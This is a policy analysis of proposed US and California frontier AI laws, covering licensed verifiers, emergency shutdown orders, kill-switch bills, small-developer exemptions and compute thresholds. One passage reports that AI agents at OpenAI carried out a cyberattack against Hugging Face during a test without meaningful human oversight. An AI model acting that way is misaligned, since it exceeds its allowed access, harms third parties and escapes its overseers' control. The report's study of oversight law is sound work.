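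The assessment also covers models that only the developer's staff use. This matters most for a private company with a powerful unreleased model, because outsiders know least about such models. The access rules are a little stronger than those for the annual audit. Any security restrictions on a verifier must be reasonable and narrowly tailored, and the verifier must describe in the report any important limits on its work.

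A developer must respond in writing to the verifier's recommendations but does not automatically have to follow them. Under the bill, regulations would specify when corrective action is compulsory. Failing to hire a verifier, denying it access or skipping a required report could cost a developer up to $1 million a day.

These measures would take time to start. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the Under Secretary would have until 28 August to write the licensing rules. The bill sets no deadline for issuing the first licence. If that happened on 1 March 2028, existing very large developers would have until 1 March 2029 to hire a verifier, and the first report might not arrive until September 2029.

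### Government testing before release

The federal government already tests some models before release. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed in August 2024 to work with OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2026 it reached similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models for security risks before release, according to California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*. These agreements give the government access to unreleased models, which an auditor who reads a company's records may never examine.

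Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, added a classified test of models' capabilities and a voluntary review for the most capable ones. Much of the order deals with cybersecurity. According to Akin's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*, it directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency and other agencies to set up a clearinghouse where developers and infrastructure operators can voluntarily coordinate finding and fixing software flaws.

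The classified test is the closest federal policy has come to a capability threshold. Keeping the test secret prevents developers from training their models on its questions, a common problem with such thresholds. But secrecy also worsens another common problem, which is that a company may not know in advance whether its model will count as one of the most capable.

It is less clear how voluntary the review is in practice. Hashim and colleagues write that a Senate bill requiring approval before release is "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach". A company that depends on government contracts, or needs federal help with power and data centres, might not feel free to refuse. If the review were a formal duty, the company would at least have a written decision to challenge.

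Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a bill on 21 July that would create a framework for testing frontier models before deployment, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The June draft that the FRONTIER Act grew out of proposed only a voluntary federal testing programme, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

### Emergency orders to stop a model

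The July FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The power would apply to frontier developers of any size and cover development and internal use as well as release. A partial order could, for instance, bar the model from biology work or limit it to certain users until the developer improved its security.

The summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan describes two stages of orders to halt. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and lasts 45 days. Before issuing one, the Secretary must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too immediate to allow this. A final order needs a written finding, lasts 90 days and can continue only if the Secretary makes a new finding.

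The developer can demand a quick hearing where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then challenge it in the federal courts in Washington. The Secretary must lift the order once the developer meets its conditions or the danger has passed. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

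A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could also stop smaller developers' models, but those developers have no verifier, so the Secretary would have to learn of a danger from an incident report, an employee or a member of the public.

OpenAI's July incident shows how hard the test might be to meet. Its agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which is conduct the bill lists. But the Secretary would also have had to show a material risk that the model would contribute to a catastrophe, which the bill defines on the same scale as California does. The Secretary might have been able to show this, since agents that can break into one company might break into a hospital network. An order could not have prevented the attack, which was over before OpenAI knew that its agents were probably responsible.

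The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would give the Department of Homeland Security a similar power. The department could order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident, and companies would have to keep the ability to shut down covered systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) gives two conditions for coverage. The computing used for training must cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices, and a company that offers the system to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

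The second condition measures revenue from one system, while California counts the revenue of the whole company. If each new model counts as a new system, even the world's most popular model would be exempt in its release year, when people know least about it. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that companies offer to others. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test and used an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to that incident, which came to light just before the bill was introduced.

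### Three federal proposals in December 2026

By early December, Congress had three broader proposals to consider. Lori Trahan has revised the July FRONTIER Act, which she wrote with Jay Obernolte, but he has not signed on to the new version. Schiff announced his MONITOR Act on 3 December. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two House Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy.

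All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stricter state laws, whereas the July FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding duties in the areas it covers.

| Proposal | Whom it covers | Who tests | Who can block release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Frontier developers | Independent verification organizations | The federal government, if a model is dangerous |
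| MONITOR Act | Developers that want to release an advanced model | Independent verification organizations | The federal government, by withholding approval |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Developers of frontier models, including models for internal use | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary, if the danger is unacceptable |

Under FRONTIER, a developer can release a model unless the government steps in, whereas MONITOR requires it to wait for approval. An understaffed regulator stops fewer dangerous models under FRONTIER and delays more of the harmless ones under MONITOR.

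MONITOR also makes it matter more whether a developer is just above a threshold, because a developer there can't sell its model until an official approves it. Since approval is required only before release, a developer might keep using the model internally while it waits, possibly to build a successor. SAFE avoids this by requiring tests before internal use too.

*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), written in September, praises the idea of independent monitors working inside AI companies and calls for a law to require them. SAFE comes closer to this than Senator Schiff's own bill in one respect, because its government evaluators would work inside the company. A resident evaluator could notice things that a visitor might miss, such as staff routinely skipping a safety check when a deadline is near. Bank examiners who work in one bank for years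 sometimes come to share its outlook, and evaluators might do the same unless they moved between companies.

FRONTIER is the least prescriptive of the three and has no binding federal safety standards. The revision adds disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, according to a Politico report relayed in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Auditors would then have a reason to find out how much of a developer's research is done by its models. The public mostly knows this from the companies' own estimates.

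SAFE would let CAISI limit that research by requiring a company to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into development, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

Unlike a threshold, a rate limit restricts how quickly training compute or capability may grow. For example, CAISI might allow a developer to triple its largest training run each year, so a company that used 10^27 operations in 2028 could use up to 3 × 10^27 in 2029. A limit on training compute would be fairly easy to check against records, but a limit on capability would be much harder to check because somebody would have to decide whether a model had become twice as capable or merely better at a particular test.

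SAFE would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three but think its timetable is a serious problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would start 18 months later. If Congress passed SAFE in March 2027, those measures would begin in September 2028.

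Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a framework from Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, that would require AI companies to get a charter to operate. Companies worth at least $1 billion would need one from Congress, and smaller companies would need one from a new federal authority. High-risk systems would have to be proven safe in isolated government facilities before release. The framework doesn't define an AI company, so it's unclear which companies it would cover. The $1 billion threshold is unusual because it depends on what investors think a company is worth, and a private company's valuation can go years without an update if the company raises no money.

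Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then have at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, by Lau and colleagues' count. They would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and about 30 House Republicans to override a Trump veto. AP found no clear agreement in Congress on what a final law should include.

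### Auditors who depend on their clients

Private auditing is weaker when the developer chooses and pays the auditor, because an auditor who finds too many faults may lose the client, and there are few other frontier developers to work for. If five very large developers shared three auditors, each auditor would have one or two clients, and losing one could cost it half or all of its income.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested how much this matters in a two-year experiment with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Factories there normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. Those auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the particulate limit, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. For about half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors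 at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent others to repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

AI auditors are probably easier to influence than auditors who check pollution readings, because a judgment about catastrophic risk often has no right answer that a second team can check. A client can therefore press for a more favorable judgment without asking anyone to falsify a number.

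The July FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary order a further assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings, which is similar to the repeat measurements, but it doesn't include random assignment or a central fund. Its main protection is that a verifier can lose its licence if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it.

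Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, defended this approach in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. He argued that fixed rules can't keep up with AI but that competing verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes" can. Under the bill, however, victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only over death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Verifiers' accountability would therefore depend mostly on whether the government was willing to cancel their licences. Officials might hesitate if that left a large developer with nobody to assess it.

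The bill requires some monitoring of this problem. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, must report each year on how many verifiers there are and how independent they are from the industry.

Government testers would not depend on developers' fees. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that, because there are only about five frontier laboratories, the government could do assessments faster and more independently than a private industry built from scratch. It also warns that an approval requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with every new model. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* raises a similar concern about the July bill, which creates the Under Secretary in one line of its definitions but gives the office a long list of rules to write.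 The bill's fees cover only the cost of registration, so Congress would have to fund the rest.

Random assignment seems the easiest of the Gujarat reforms to add. The Under Secretary could match each developer with a licensed verifier and change the match every few years. Developers would object to letting in a verifier they hadn't chosen, but the bill already requires verifiers to keep secrets and declare conflicts of interest.

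### Secret tests and the right to object

A developer can't easily challenge a result if it doesn't know what the test measured. Suppose government testers conclude that a model can break into power stations. The company might suspect that the testers gave the model passwords no real attacker would have, but it can't argue the point without seeing the test. Outsiders can't judge the result either, and an administration that disliked a company could classify the test to hide an unfair decision.

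Publishing the whole test could show criminals which attacks work and let developers train models to pass without making them safer. The government could instead publish the abilities it tests for, the score that causes concern and the conditions of the test, while keeping the questions secret. Company staff with security clearances could examine the unpublished parts.

The July FRONTIER Act's rules for emergency orders offer some protection of this kind. An order must describe the danger, the restrictions and what would end them. If the Secretary has published methods relevant to the finding, the Secretary must apply them and include the results. A court can also examine secret evidence in private. The voluntary review under Executive Order 14409 involves less formal power, but if a company delays a model because officials quietly pressed it to, a court may have no decision to review.

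### The time that approval takes

An approval requirement delays useful models as well as dangerous ones. In cybersecurity, the same model may be both, because an AI that is better at repairing software flaws is also better at exploiting them, a point quoted in California Insider. Holding such a model back for two months keeps it from both criminals and the engineers who protect hospitals.

A fixed waiting period delays each model but doesn't make releases less frequent. If a developer finishes a major model every three months and each one needs a 30-day review, customers get every model 30 days late but still get a new one every three months. The delay grows if reviews pile up or have no end date. A developer with foreign competitors also loses more than one whose rivals all have to wait, unless the rule applies to every model sold in the country.

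Officials could shorten the delay by starting the review before training ends, which would be easier with evaluators already inside the company. They could also give defenders early access during the review. A law could treat a model as approved if the government does not object by a deadline, but an understaffed regulator would then approve models it had not examined. If the law instead treated a missed deadline as a refusal, the staff shortage would keep safe models off the market.

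## Exemptions for smaller developers and the cost to innovation

Published frameworks, audits and waiting periods cost developers money. Legislators worry that small companies can't afford them and will stop building models or never start, so frontier AI laws exempt some developers and give others lighter duties.

### Who is exempt, and from what

The compute threshold exempts more companies than any other rule. A company that has never begun to train a frontier model has no duties under California's SB 53, and King points out that the federal FRONTIER Act would also impose no requirements on the vast majority of AI companies. Earlier versions of SB 53 covered some less powerful models too. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the removal of those models from the bill among the concessions to its opponents. California now encourages, but does not require, frontier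 developers to report serious incidents involving their smaller models.

The other exemptions are narrower:

| Who benefits | Law | What they escape | What they still have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less | SB 53 (California) | Safety framework, risk summaries, reports on internal use, the Act's civil penalties | Publish basic facts about each model, report incidents, protect safety staff who raise concerns |
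| Frontier developers below the lower size tier | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Safety framework, annual audit, licensed assessor | Publish a report on each model, report incidents |
| Large developers below the upper size tier | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Licensed assessor | Publish a framework, hire a compliance auditor |
| Universities doing academic research | RAISE Act (New York) | Everything | Nothing |
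| Providers of free, open-weight models | EU AI Act | Technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model | Have a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data |
| Small and medium-sized companies | EU code of practice | Some of the detail in reports | Meet the code's other commitments |

SB 53 has no exemption for universities. Its revenue test counts income of any kind, so a private university with a large hospital could qualify as a large frontier developer if it trained a frontier model. Few universities could afford to train one. The Act provides for planning a public computing cluster, CalCompute, because academic researchers lack the computing power to work at the scale of the big developers. If the state built a large enough cluster, universities could train frontier models on it, and the lack of an exemption would begin to affect them.

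A developer releases an open-weight model by publishing its parameters, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. The EU exemption applies only if the licence is free. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model doesn't qualify if people may use it only for research or if its provider charges for access. The exemption also ends once a model poses systemic risk under the AI Act. California has no equivalent exemption, and its definition of deployment is broad enough to cover publishing a model's weights.

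Publishing the weights lets independent experts examine a model, which is a reason to require less paperwork. But it also lets criminals remove the safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies. The EU's cut-off is a reasonable response, since outside scrutiny is most valuable when a mistake would do limited damage.

SB 53 also exempts certain harms, whatever the developer's size. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal government activity, falls in share prices, and information that people could find in much the same form somewhere other than a foundation model.

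### The argument for sparing small developers

Legislators seldom spell out the whole argument for exempting small companies. It needs something like these steps:

1. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so a company pays about the same however large it is.
2. A fixed cost takes a bigger share of a small company's budget.
3. Small companies produce many of the new ideas in an industry, so burdening them slows innovation.
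4. Small companies pose less risk, so the public loses little safety if the law spares them.
5. The law should therefore exempt small companies or give them lighter duties.

The claim about budget shares is simple arithmetic. The others depend on evidence, and the evidence for them is uneven.

### One bill for three developers

Suppose full compliance costs $5 million a year, with twelve staff at $300,000 each and $1.4 million for lawyers and outside evaluators. Suppose safety testing adds 0.2% of the developer's spending, because bigger developers have more to test, and a lighter set of duties would cost a flat $100,000.

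| Developer's annual spending | Fixed cost of $5 million | Fixed cost plus testing | Lighter duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 10% | 10.2% | 0.2% |
| $1 billion | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.01% |
| $20 billion | 0.025% | 0.225% | 0.0005% |

A $5 million compliance cost would equal a little over two hours of spending for the largest developer, but a tenth of the smallest developer's budget, or perhaps a dozen researchers. Lighter duties would therefore make a large difference to the smallest developer.

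But California's rules are unlikely to apply to the smallest developer. At 2024 prices, a training run at the American compute threshold costs around $140 million, nearly three times that developer's annual budget. A company that can pay for such a run in a year would spend at most 3.6% of its budget on the $5 million bill. The compute threshold therefore already protects the companies that fixed costs would hurt most, while California's revenue test protects companies for which those costs are a minor burden. This could change as computing gets cheaper. If prices fell by two-thirds, the run would cost about $47 million, just within the smallest developer's annual budget.

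Unlike the cost of paperwork, the cost of delay grows with the company. A company that spends $50 million a year spends about $4 million during a month-long wait for approval, and one that spends $20 billion a year spends about $1.7 billion. The fixed-cost argument therefore does little to justify exempting small developers from a waiting period. They may still need relief, because a company with one product has nothing else to sell while it waits.

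### French companies with 49 workers

Some of the most detailed evidence on size thresholds comes from France, where a company takes on extra employment duties when it reaches 50 workers. It must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, appoint a union representative and send the labour ministry detailed information about its staff. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses tax records for French companies from 1995 to 2007, and bases its main estimates on manufacturers in 2000. Compared with the smooth pattern of company sizes that economists usually find, far more companies had 49 workers or slightly fewer, and fewer had between 50 and about 58. About 12% of companies with 49 workers stayed at that size for two years running, compared with 4% of those with 47 workers and 2% of those with 52.

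From the size of this bulge and the shortage of larger companies, they inferred that the duties cost as much as a 2.3% tax on labour. That figure depends on how quickly a company becomes harder to manage as it grows, and other assumptions gave anything from 0.7% to 5.9%. The fixed part of the cost came out negative, at minus 94% of one worker's annual pay. Garicano and colleagues suggest that collecting the required information may also help managers run the company better. At 50 workers the total is

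50 × 0.023 − 0.941 = 0.209

or about a fifth of one worker's pay. Even so small a cost can hold a company back, because one that would ideally employ 51 people loses almost nothing by stopping at 49.

The French costs grow with the workforce, which counts against the claim that compliance costs are mostly fixed. The French case also shows that a threshold can itself cause economic losses. Garicano and colleagues estimate the loss at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. Both figures exclude any benefits of the rules, such as safer workplaces, which a legislature would have to weigh against the loss.

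*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, by Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, examines how the same threshold affects innovation. The share of companies that innovate drops sharply just below 50 workers. Companies generally innovate more when foreign demand for their products rises, but those just below the threshold respond much less. Aghion and colleagues estimate that the rules reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7%, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. The harm was confined to incremental patents, because a company that expects a new idea to take it past the threshold has a reason to pursue one that would bring enough growth to justify the extra duties.

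Neither study shows that an exemption makes small companies more inventive. The companies that held back most were those just below the threshold, which would lose their exemption if they grew. A legislature that wants to protect innovation should therefore consider how much a company's duties increase at the threshold, as well as where to set it. By this measure, the FRONTIER Act's tiers are better than a single threshold because each tier adds only some of the duties.

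### What disclosure costs American companies

American securities law allows a similar test because several disclosure and governance duties depend on a listed company's public float, the market value of the shares that outsiders hold. *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2022) examined thresholds of $25 million, $75 million and $700 million, using company filings from 1994 to 2018. The $75 million threshold comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an accounting law Congress passed in 2002 after several corporate frauds. Companies below the threshold don't have to pay an outside auditor to check their internal financial controls.

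Companies clustered below each threshold only while it was in force, mostly by replacing shares with debt, without changing how they operated. Taking on more debt than is ideal costs a company money, so Ewens and colleagues could estimate how much a company would pay to avoid the rules. The published version, *Regulatory costs of being public* (2024), estimates that each set of rules costs companies near the thresholds 1.2% to 1.8% of their market value. All three together cost the median listed company 4.3%, with a range of 2.1% to 6.3% under different assumptions.

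These findings support the fixed-cost premise better than the French ones do. Ewens and colleagues concluded that much of the cost is fixed and that smaller companies bear a disproportionate share. The Sarbanes-Oxley exemption seems to have spared many of them. But the clustering below $75 million was fairly modest and had almost disappeared after 2009. Weak clustering doesn't prove that compliance had become cheap, since changing a company's financing to stay small is also costly.

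The same research provides little evidence that these rules kept companies off the stock market. In a sample of 21,066 venture-backed companies, abolishing the Sarbanes-Oxley requirements would have raised a company's yearly chance of listing after 2000 from 0.95% to 0.96%. Abolishing all the measured costs would have raised it to 1.4%, an increase equal to only 7.4% of the fall in that chance since the 1990s.

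Regulation can burden mid-sized companies more than small ones. A study published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, found that the average US company spends between 1.3% and 3.3% of its wage bill on complying with regulation, and that the share is highest at around 500 employees. Exemptions may explain part of this pattern, because a company of 500 has outgrown many of them but can't yet spread the cost over tens of thousands of workers. If AI follows the same pattern, the burden will be heaviest for developers just above a threshold.

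### Estimates for AI laws

There appears to be no published estimate of what SB 53 costs a developer. The European Commission's 2021 assessment of the AI Act's likely costs doesn't cover the duties on general-purpose models, which legislators added later.

AEI, a Washington think tank that tends to favour light regulation, calls compliance cost estimates for AI legislation "notoriously unreliable". AEI (2025) had four language models act as compliance officers and estimate the hours needed to comply with AB 1018, a California bill on automated decisions. The resulting cost estimates ranged from $2 million to $6 million per company over a decade. These estimates are guesses, and AB 1018 is a different kind of law from SB 53. The models may also make the same mistakes because they were trained on much of the same text.

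Companies' forecasts of their own compliance costs also deserve suspicion. Advisers to private investment funds have extra duties to the SEC once they manage $150 million, and many stay just below that amount even though it limits their pay. *The Cost of Private Fund Regulation* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) used this clustering to estimate an average compliance cost of $54,000 a year from 2013 to 2022. The SEC had predicted a range that included this figure, while most industry estimates were far higher. This is only one case, and regulators can also underestimate costs.

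Fear of a penalty also burdens developers. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups complained that SB 53 allowed a $1 million fine for what might be a paperwork error. They wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation. That grace period would do little harm for late or incomplete documents, but it would be a poor concession for incident reports because the harm comes from the delay.

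### What carries over to a dozen developers

Researchers could detect an unusually large number of firms with 49 workers because France had about 200,000 manufacturers. With perhaps a dozen frontier developers in the world, one company just below a threshold could be there by chance. Nobody will be able to estimate the cost of SB 53 by counting companies just below its thresholds, so regulators would have to ask developers what they spend on compliance and check the figures.

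Frontier developers also have less reason to stay small. Suppose a company keeps 40 cents of profit from each extra dollar of sales and would spend $5 million a year on full compliance. Turning customers away to stay under the $500 million threshold would increase its profit only if its revenue would otherwise be between $500 million and $512.5 million. Above that range, the lost profit exceeds the saving. A company growing as fast as the leading developers would pass through the range in days or weeks.

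Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports a worry that companies might stay just below the compute threshold or restructure to avoid the revenue threshold. The first seems more plausible, because a developer loses little capability by stopping a training run slightly early. Restructuring would be harder, because California counts affiliates' revenue toward the threshold.

The finding most likely to apply to AI developers is that companies would rather change their accounts than their business. Listed companies swapped shares for debt, and an AI developer near the FRONTIER Act's spending threshold could similarly reclassify some of its chip costs as costs of serving customers. The French growth estimates are much less applicable because they describe thousands of ordinary manufacturers that stopped hiring, and because patents are a poor measure of progress in an industry that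 keeps many of its methods secret.

### Do small developers innovate more and endanger less?

Many new AI products come from small companies, but most of these companies build on models that someone else trained. A law that covers only frontier developers does not apply to them, so their inventiveness is a reason for a high compute threshold but is little help in deciding where to set a revenue threshold. There are too few frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue to tell whether they are unusually inventive, which is the relevant question for California's revenue test.

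The law might still affect small companies indirectly. Brookings reports that some venture capital investors fear higher costs for the start-ups they fund, because customers and investors may come to expect the same risk assessments from every company. Other investors see good governance as a sign that a company is ready to grow. For example, writing a short safety policy to win a hospital's business would add to a start-up's expenses, but it would also give the hospital information it wants.

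Small developers pose less risk on average, because dangerous abilities have mostly appeared first in expensive models. Anthropic relied on this premise when it supported California's exemptions. The trade groups responded by citing DeepSeek as a counterexample.

DeepSeek's models used remarkably little computing. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion parameters on each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives

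6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

V3's training compute was a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that R1, which it built from V3, performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek had a hedge fund behind it, so it was not a typical small start-up. Still, its results show that a model can be much more capable than its training compute suggests, at least for a while. An exemption based on average risk will sometimes cover the developers that the public would most want to know about.

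### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes the rules that govern it to its own advantage. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that established companies often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. In October 2025, about two weeks after SB 53 became law, David Sacks, then an AI adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of pursuing such a strategy.

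The charge has some logic. Large developers already employ safety staff and publish test results, so a law requiring everyone to do the same would cost them little extra, while a newcomer would have to build a department from nothing. In a letter to the legislature, Anthropic said SB 53 would formalise practices that it and many other frontier developers already followed. It also gave a public-spirited reason, that competition might otherwise tempt developers to cut back their safety programmes. Anthropic could have had both motives, and the letter can't show which mattered more.

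The size threshold is the best reply to the claim that Anthropic supported SB 53 to burden start-ups, since a company with that aim would hardly have praised the bill for exempting them. Brookings estimated that the bill's heavier duties applied to about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. These are the rivals Anthropic would have been burdening, and a few million dollars a year would be a minor expense for any of them. Rules with a size threshold can also favour small companies. In their French study, Garicano and colleagues found that, if wages could fall freely, the rules would raise small companies' profits by about 7% and lower large companies' profits by more than 1%. The small companies gained because wages fell, however, and a handful of AI developers is unlikely to cause such a fall.

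The request that best fits the theory came from trade groups that criticized the bill. Their objection to the size test was sound, but acting on it would have placed more requirements on their large members' smaller competitors.

Capture can also weaken rules. Before SB 53 passed, the legislature dropped independent audits, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust who was covered. It also removed protections for contractors who report dangers, so an outside tester has less protection than an employee. The Assembly Committee describes these changes as responses to opponents' concerns. They mostly helped large developers, since the size test already exempted small ones from most of the bill. The cuts show more industry influence on SB 53 than the duties that remained.

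Size thresholds would be a weaker answer to the objection that regulation favors established developers if the law required approval before release. Established developers could keep selling their approved models during a long review, while a newcomer with one model would have no income. Exempting small newcomers would address most of the objection, but the exemption would then have to cover models that might be dangerous.

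### A small developer with a leading model

Suppose a company has 60 employees, $20 million in revenue and $90 million in annual spending. It downloads an open-weight model that another developer trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, and trains it further with 8 × 10^24 more operations. The resulting model is as good as any large developer's model at breaking into computer networks.

California's law doesn't cover this small company. Even if the state counts both developers' training, the total is 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well below the threshold of 10^26. The FRONTIER Act doesn't cover the company either, and the Commerce Secretary's emergency power, which applies only to frontier models, would not cover its model. In Europe, the company would not have a provider's duties because it added only 27% of the original training compute, less than the one-third threshold. The original developer has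 duties for the model it released, but it may know nothing about what the small company did with it.

King proposes that a model should also count as a frontier model if it scores high enough on any of the demanding tests that the Commerce Department would choose and update. That would bring this company under the lowest tier of the FRONTIER Act, which would require it to publish a report on the model and tell the government about serious incidents, but not to have an auditor.

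That seems about right for a company of this size, because duties differ in how much of their cost is fixed. Reporting incidents and leaving employees free to warn the authorities cost almost nothing until something goes wrong, so a small company has little claim to an exemption from either duty. An annual audit is expensive even in a year without incidents, so relief makes more sense there. Testing for dangerous abilities is a harder case, because it is expensive but is also what the public most needs from this company. If a full test cost $2 million, it would take 2.2% of the company's budget. The government could pay for the test or run it, which would spare the company the cost while still ensuring that its model is examined.

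Somebody would still have to decide which companies to test. If 500 small companies a year modified strong models, full tests for all of them would cost $1 billion. A quick automated test at $20,000 each would cost $10 million, and full tests for the 20 most worrying models would add $40 million. The quick test would miss some models whose abilities appear only with better tools or more computing time. It would also miss any company the government didn't know about, which could easily include one with 60 employees and no duty to register.

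## Changing a threshold after it is law

Few companies with 60 employees have a leading model today, but such cases should become more common each year the compute threshold stays at 10^26 operations. Legislators wrote that number into law as a constant, while developers keep using more compute in their largest training runs and need less of it to reach any given level of performance.

### Growth and efficiency

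The threshold of 10^26 operations dates from October 2023. Epoch AI's central projection has the largest training run growing 4.6-fold a year. A threshold that rose at that rate would have increased about 113-fold by December 2026, to roughly 10^28. A company that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations today counts as a frontier developer in California, although the leaders may be using many times as much. Orrick calls this "scope creep". Maldonado objects in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that a threshold meant for a handful of systems is on course to cover a couple of hundred.

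Efficiency has the opposite effect. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. That is an efficiency gain of 2.8 times a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in January 2025 that the rate had reached about four times a year. Three times a year is therefore a reasonable central case, and six is a fast one.

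If efficiency improves by a factor of *E* each year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls tenfold in

years = log 10 / log *E*

If the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold a year, the central case, it falls tenfold in about 25 months. If it falls sixfold a year, the fast case, this takes about 15 months. A model that needs 10^26 operations in January 2027 would need 10^25, the European threshold, by February 2029 in the central case and by April 2028 in the fast one. These dates are rough, because Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, and the computation needed for a particular dangerous ability may fall at a different rate. Some improvements also work best at large scale, so small developers may gain less from them.

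Spending thresholds drift in the same way. Suppose that each year efficiency triples and a dollar buys 30% more computing. The cost of reaching a given capability then falls by a factor of 3.9 a year, so a model that costs $140 million to train would cost about $9 million two years later. Inflation matters much less. At 3% a year, California's $500 million revenue threshold would still be worth about $372 million in today's money after a decade.

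Whether to raise or lower a compute threshold over time depends on the law's purpose. If a legislature wants to watch the few leading companies, because new dangers tend to appear there first, the threshold should rise as the largest training runs grow. If it wants to cover every model above a certain level of danger, the threshold should fall as training becomes more efficient.

Suppose the first model that can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus appears in 2027 and takes 10^27 operations to train. If the compute needed to match it falls threefold each year, a developer could do so with about 10^26 operations in 2029 and 10^25 in 2031. By then, a threshold that rose with the leading developers' compute would be far above that level. Stronger models elsewhere would not make this one safer, but the intervening years might. For example, companies that make DNA to order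 could screen their customers better, and health agencies could prepare. How much the extra time helps varies by danger and can't be determined from a compute figure.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act covered distilled models, which developers train on a larger model's answers, to close one way around the compute threshold. Maldonado notes that the March 2026 amendments removed this provision.

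### California's annual recommendation

Only the legislature can change the thresholds in California's SB 53. Each year, starting by 1 January 2027, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in its list of reports agencies owe the legislature, showed no filing in August 2026. As far as is known, the department had not published its first recommendations by early December.

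The department has to consider how simple a definition is, whether outsiders can verify it and whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover its model. These criteria favour a compute threshold over capability tests. The department must also aim for a definition that covers models at the frontier, which is a reason to raise the threshold. The legislature has acknowledged that models behind the frontier may also become dangerous, but a definition that follows the frontier would not cover them.

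A change would also take time. If the department recommends a new number on 1 January 2027 and the legislature adopts it that year, an ordinary statute would take effect on 1 January 2028. The department reviewed only public comments that arrived before 1 June 2026, so those comments would be at least 19 months old by then. At Epoch AI's projected rate, the largest training run grows elevenfold in 19 months.

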